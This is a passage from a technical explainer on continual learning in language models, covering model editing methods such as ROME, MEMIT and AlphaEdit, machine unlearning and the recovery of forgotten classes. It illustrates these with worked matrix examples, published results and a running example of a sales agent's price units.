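| AITZ | 42.1% | 57.1% |
| AndroidControl | 43.5% | 51.4% |
| GUI-Odyssey | 75.8% | 72.3% |

Agent-Dice greatly improved scores on the two earlier tasks but slightly lowered the score on the last one. With a second model, the last task's score fell more, from 63.8% to 54.3%. Simpler ways of merging models came close to Agent-Dice, and one scored slightly higher on AITZ. The first model finished only 2% to 14% of complete tasks without an error. Wu and colleagues published the work in the peer-reviewed *Findings of ACL 2026*.

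In *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, Singh, Martinez and colleagues (2025) use the angle between gradients to decide whether to accept an update, remove the part that conflicts, or discard it. They report less forgetting on small image datasets.

### Protecting what is no longer true

When new training conflicts with old training, it may be damaging a good skill or correcting a false belief. None of these methods alone distinguishes the two cases. EWC measures how much the old answers depend on a weight, but not whether those answers are still right.

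Suppose the correct answer to the small network's first old question changes from 3 to 6. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for moving the important weight balances the error on the new answer, and the network settles on 4.5, which was never correct. Replay gives the same result if the rehearsal set still contains the old question with its old answer. If someone removes that question and keeps the other one, the network answers 6 and 1. Besides scoring better, replay lets people read and correct the examples. An importance value in EWC combines the effects of many examples, so removing one belief from it requires recalculating the value from the remaining data.

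Agent-Dice can discard a correction when most tasks changed the weight in the opposite direction. For example, if two older tasks moved a weight toward dividing by 100 and one new task moved it back, the method would discard the new change.

On-policy training can preserve accidental steps. Suppose the sales model clears the cache in 95% of its attempts, and 60% of attempts succeed whether or not it does. Then 57% of all attempts succeed with the step and 3% succeed without it. If the model is trained only on the successes, it sees the step in 57 of every 60 examples and keeps clearing the cache 95% of the time. A reward for shorter runs would discourage the step, but it would also discourage the backup that prevents a failure once in 200 runs.

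These conclusions are inferred from how the methods work, because the experiments mostly counted any change in an old answer as a loss. Two results do bear on them directly. In self-distillation, the student sometimes copied its teacher by beginning replies with "Based on the text...", although only the teacher had been given a text. The researchers suppressed this by ignoring the first few word fragments during training, which wouldn't remove an unnecessary step in the middle of a routine. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model on ten rounds of edits to facts, freezing one layer after the first round helped it keep its edits, raising the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%. Freezing six layers throughout lowered the rate to 51.5%, apparently because it made the model harder to edit.

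It is therefore safest to train the model on material that is likely to stay true. Dorovatas and colleagues want weight updates to improve general abilities rather than memorize individual records. For the sales model, the company could use some tables in cents and others in dollars, and state the unit in every training example. The model would then learn to convert prices according to the stated unit, and the current unit could stay in the file. The company could leave the cache step out of training until a test shows that it matters.

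## How can one belief be changed or removed in a model's weights?

If the company kept the price unit out of its training examples, the weights contain nothing to correct in week 20. Suppose instead that the sales model learned from nineteen weeks of reports to answer "cents" whenever someone asks about the orders table. More training could teach it the new answer but might damage other skills. Model editing calculates a change to the weights that should alter only that answer. If a customer wants their address removed, there is no new answer to teach, so the company needs unlearning, which tries to make the model behave as if it had never learned the address.

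### A layer that looks things up

Each layer of a language model contains a block with two matrices. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, treat the second matrix as a store of facts, as earlier researchers had done. When the model reads "The latest Olympic Game was held in", the first matrix helps to produce a list of numbers, called the key. The second matrix turns the key into another list, the value, which steers the model toward "Paris". With $W$ for the second matrix, $k$ for the key and $v$ for the value,

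$$Wk = v$$

To edit a fact, a method finds the key for the question, works out a value that would produce the new answer, and changes $W$ so that the key gives that value. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this for one fact at a time. They chose where to edit after experiments suggested that recalling a fact depends mostly on a few blocks in the middle of the model. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simplified form of the change that ROME adds to $W$:

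$$\Delta = \frac{(v_1 - Wk_1)\,k_1^\top}{k_1^\top k_1}$$

Here $k_1$ is the key to edit and $v_1$ is its new value. The term in brackets is the difference between $v_1$ and the value the matrix currently gives for $k_1$.

For an invented example with two-number lists, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The key (1, 1) should now give (1, 3), and the key (1, 0) should keep giving (1, 0). The gap for the first key is (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2), so

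$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key now gives (1, 3), but the other key gives (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). The two keys overlap, which causes the same damage as in the network with two weights.

### Editing only where nothing is stored

AlphaEdit allows only changes that have no effect on the protected keys. Mathematicians call the set of such changes a null space. In the example, the key (1, 0) picks out the first number in each row of the matrix, so the edit may not touch the first column. It can still add 2 to the second number in the second row:

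| | Rows added to $W$ | Output for (1, 1), should be (1, 3) | Output for (1, 0), should stay (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Plain edit | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Projected edit | (0, 0) and (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |

In general, a projection matrix $P$ removes the forbidden part of any change. If $k_0$ is a protected key, then $\Delta P k_0 = 0$, and the output for $k_0$ stays the same. Projecting the finished plain edit would not be enough. Its second row would shrink from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the edited key would give only (1, 2). AlphaEdit therefore includes the projection when it solves for the edit:

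$$\Delta = R K_1^\top P\,\big(K_p K_p^\top P + K_1 K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys to edit, $R$ contains their gaps, and $K_p$ contains the keys from earlier edits, which the method also tries to preserve. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes. (The projected edit in the table leaves out that penalty. With it, the edit would stop halfway, at (1, 2).)

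MEMIT, a 2023 successor to ROME that can edit thousands of facts at once, weighs the old keys against the new ones instead of forbidding changes:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \big(K_p K_p^\top + K_1 K_1^\top + K_0 K_0^\top\big)^{-1}$$

where $K_0$ contains the protected keys. Suresh and Hariharan write that MEMIT has no term to protect existing knowledge, but this formula, from Fang and colleagues, has one. In the small example, it even produces the same edit as the projection.

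The methods differ when the matrix has no free space. If the key (0, 1) must also keep its value, MEMIT spreads the error across all three outputs, giving (1, 2.33) for the edited key and (1, 0.67) and (0, 1.67) for the protected ones. The projection allows no change, so both protected outputs stay correct but the edit is not made.

A real layer has thousands of dimensions, and some of them matter very little to existing facts. To find them, Fang and colleagues compute keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and treat the directions these keys barely use as free to change. The protection is therefore approximate and only covers knowledge that resembles the sample. Wikipedia has no entry on the company's refunds table, so after an edit to the model's belief about the orders table, the model might no longer give the unit for refunds as cents.

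### Thousands of edits

Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 false facts into Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. They counted an edit as successful if the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The AlphaEdit method succeeded in 98.9% of cases, MEMIT in 65.7% and ROME in 64.4%. On neighboring facts that should not have changed, the model's score fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, scores on general language tests held up through 3,000 edits.

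Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the success rates at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000:

| Edits so far | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.3% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 97.8% |

A score near 50% means that the model prefers the new answer no more often than chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free space may run out at around 5,000 edits. But that wouldn't explain why GPT-J almost fully recovered after another 5,000, and they leave open whether its recovery is an error in the evaluation. Four different models also scored within one point of each other, which is odd. Someone should repeat the measurement at 5,000 edits before relying on it as a limit.

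Other evidence suggests damage, though. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Some models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, although their success rates matched those in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code was responsible.

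AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. It reached 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma 2 2B, which rescales a block's output before passing it on. AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that the output passes through unchanged, and Suresh and Hariharan think this mismatch may explain the lower score.

### Letting the model finish its answer

Comparing two probabilities is an easy test because the model doesn't have to write anything. Other common tests are easy because they feed the model the correct words as it answers, so an early mistake can't lead to a later one, and stop it once its answer is as long as the correct one. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct Llama 2's wrong answers to questions, then had the model write its answers without this help. On average, 38.5% of the corrections worked, compared with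 about 96% in the usual tests.

Much of the difference came from what the model wrote after a correct start. For example, an edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, but then kept repeating his name. In a test on Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 95.4% when the researchers cut off each answer at the right length and 47.8% when they let the model generate text until it stopped.

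After 1,000 edits, made one at a time, the average success rate was 9.3%. The paper's table shows that this average includes FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, although the text presents it as the average without FT-M. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other methods averaged about 3%. But FT-M preserved only 0.4% to 20.4% of the answers to unrelated questions, depending on the model.

Yang, Sun and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit, so we don't know how much of its 98.9% would remain under their tests. Their results also come from fairly small models that are now several generations old.

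### Do the consequences change too?

If someone edits a model to say that Prince has a different sibling, other answers should change as well. *RippleEdits*, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, tests this, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates its questions with the Prince example. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for 100 edits, each made separately:

| Kind of question | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
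|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 18.8% | 21.0% |
| Fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 25.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect description | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% | 0% |
| Another name | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | 13.1% | 100% |
| Fact that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 22.0% | 59.7% |

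AlphaEdit scored perfectly on the alternative names but poorly on most of the consequences. The scores of zero may be weak evidence about editing, because the model might not have been able to answer such indirect questions before the edit either.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J. Across the five, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, but the model lost 64.7% of the nearby facts that it had known and should have kept. AlphaEdit lost the most, 71.2%, despite its mathematical protection. These nearby facts were often about the same subject as the edit, and the losses tended to be larger where their keys were closer to the edited key.

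The editing method JNO plans new values for the edited fact and its consequences together. It limits changes that would come close to facts worth keeping, and it refuses an edit if the plan looks too risky. On Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 58.2% on questions that combine several facts, compared with 43.2% for AlphaEdit. On one of the two scores for preserving other facts, it reached 63.8%, compared with AlphaEdit's 41.4%. It got the edited facts right slightly less often, 96.2% of the time compared with 99.2%, partly because it refused 3.7% of the requests.

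Every method in that comparison received a list of the related facts to change, which may be why AlphaEdit did much better on logical consequences here (60.5%) than in *SUIT*. The scores don't show that an edit changes consequences that aren't listed. *ChainEdit* (2025) also uses logical rules to work out the consequences and include them in the edit. *PropMEND* (2025) instead trains a second network to produce updates that spread to the consequences.

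For the sales model, someone would have to remember that the 50,000 threshold depends on the unit and add the threshold to the list. External memory can store that dependence when the agent first works out the threshold, but the weights contain no record of which beliefs were derived from which.

### Removing knowledge without replacing it

The most reliable way to remove something from a model is to train a new one without it, but this takes far too much compute to do for every request. The usual alternative is to train the existing model to fail on the unwanted material while still succeeding on everything else.

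Xing, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning*, an ICML paper, combine this with learning something new. During the forgetting stage, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{keep}} + L_{\text{new}} + \beta\,\max(0,\; B - L_{\text{forget}})$$

plus a penalty that limits how many parts of the model change. Each $L$ is the model's error on one set of examples, and $\beta$ sets how much forgetting counts. The last term rewards a higher error on the unwanted examples, but only up to the limit $B$. If $B$ is 10, raising that error from 4 to 10 reduces the term from 6 to 0, and raising it further gains nothing. Without a limit, the error could grow forever and make training unstable.

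A good score has to reflect both halves of the task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Knowledge Localization and Isolation for Continual Forgetting of Pre-trained Vision Models*, use

$$H = \frac{2\,A_{\text{keep}}\,D}{A_{\text{keep}} + D}$$

where $A_{\text{keep}}$ is the accuracy on what the model should keep and $D$ is the drop in accuracy on what it should forget. A model that forgets everything scores 0 because $A_{\text{keep}}$ is 0, and a model that forgets nothing scores 0 because $D$ is 0.

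### Forgotten classes that came back

Xing and colleagues tested whether a model should forget first or learn first. They started with an image classifier that could recognize 100 classes of object, and had it forget five of them and learn five new ones from a collection of bird photographs.

| Stage | Accuracy on 95 kept classes | Accuracy on 5 new classes | Accuracy on 5 unwanted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
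| Start | 88.1% | 0% | 84.4% |
| After forgetting | 86.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| After forgetting, then learning | 86.9% | 94.0% | 80.8% |
| After learning, then forgetting | 86.4% | 91.7% | 0% |

The model seemed to have lost the five unwanted classes, but training it on birds brought them back almost completely, even though the training data included only the new classes and the kept ones. Xing and colleagues found that forgetting mostly changed the later layers, which deal with meaning, while learning mostly changed the earlier ones, which detect simple features. They think the changes to the early layers made the later ones stop suppressing the old classes. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, much like the facts in Zheng and colleagues' tests of spurious forgetting.

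They recommend learning first and forgetting second. This works for a single update, but a continual learning system keeps receiving new ones. They also tested learning, forgetting and then learning again on a task that involved labeling the parts of an image. On one dataset, the score for the unwanted classes started at 68.3%, fell to 0.1% after forgetting and rose to 45.5% after the second round of learning. A continual learning system would therefore have to repeat the forgetting after every update, or at least check whether it needs to.

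The return was much weaker when the task was to find objects in photographs. The score for unwanted classes started at 44.5%, fell to 3.4%, and then rose to 7.7% in one test and 11.1% in another.

*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as the researchers removed more knowledge, then partly recovered when they taught the model again. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model that had lost the material could also learn it again. A better test would compare how fast the model relearns with how fast a model that never knew the material learns it.

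### One request after another

Requests to forget usually arrive over time, and each one can undo an earlier one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had image classifiers forget 20 of their 100 classes, then another 20, and so on, four times. These are the results for objects, with everyday photographs:

| Method | Average $H$ | Earlier forgotten classes: after request 2 | After request 3 | After request 4 |
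|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 85.2 | 70.7% | 67.6% | 73.7% |
| DER++ | 85.6 | 62.8% | 28.2% | 23.9% |
| GS-LoRA | 85.9 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Their method | 87.0 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

DELETE carried out each new forgetting request almost perfectly, but after the fourth request the model still recognized about three-quarters of the images from the classes it was supposed to have forgotten earlier. $H$ doesn't reflect this because it covers only the latest request, so DELETE and GS-LoRA score nearly the same on it.

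Yang, Zhang and colleagues look for layers that respond more strongly to the unwanted images than to the others. Within those layers, they train a small set of added weights that target the difference and freeze the rest. Their method scores slightly higher than GS-LoRA in the table. The gap was larger on a set of faces, where their average $H$ was 74.7 and GS-LoRA's was 70.0.

Their comparison doesn't include a model trained from the start on only the remaining images. The version they call "retrain" used just a small store of saved examples and did badly on everything. The sequence didn't include learning new classes between requests, which restored the unwanted classes in Xing and colleagues' experiment. Image classes are also easier to separate than facts in a language model, where a customer's address could appear in an invoice, a complaint and a delivery note.

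### When to correct the file instead

A correction in external memory is the better way to update the unit of the orders table. The company can date the correction, keep the old value for backups and undo the change if it is wrong. An edit to the weights would permanently replace "cents" with "dollars", so a model recalculating week 12 might use the wrong unit unless it also found the old record.

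Yang, Sun and colleagues didn't test corrections placed in the context, but they acknowledge that these may work better for answering questions. Storing a correction outside the weights isn't enough, however. GRACE, one of the six methods they tested, keeps its edits in a separate module. After 1,000 edits, it left every unrelated answer unchanged but produced only about 2% of the corrected answers.

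To erase an address that its model was trained on, a company has to change or replace the model. An instruction not to reveal the address would leave it in the weights, where a cleverly worded question might still extract it.

A correction in the file conflicts with the weights if they still contain the old belief. In Poikarayil and colleagues' test, an outdated sentence in the list could make models return to the answer they learned in training, even though their instructions were to trust only the list. An outdated record may therefore be especially risky when it matches the old belief in the weights, which is another reason to retire "prices are in cents" from current use.

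The model can also fall back on what is stored in its weights when the search finds nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search finds the current unit for 95 of 100 reports and the model uses it 98% of the time. If the model otherwise uses "cents", about 6.9 reports are wrong, 5 because the search failed and 1.9 because the model didn't use the unit in the file. Editing the weights could reduce this to about 2.1 if the edit works 70% of the time, which is roughly what ROME achieved for single corrections on Llama 3 8B. But the company could get almost the same result without changing the model by having the agent stop and ask whenever it finds no unit in the file. Then 1.9 reports would be wrong and 5 would be late.
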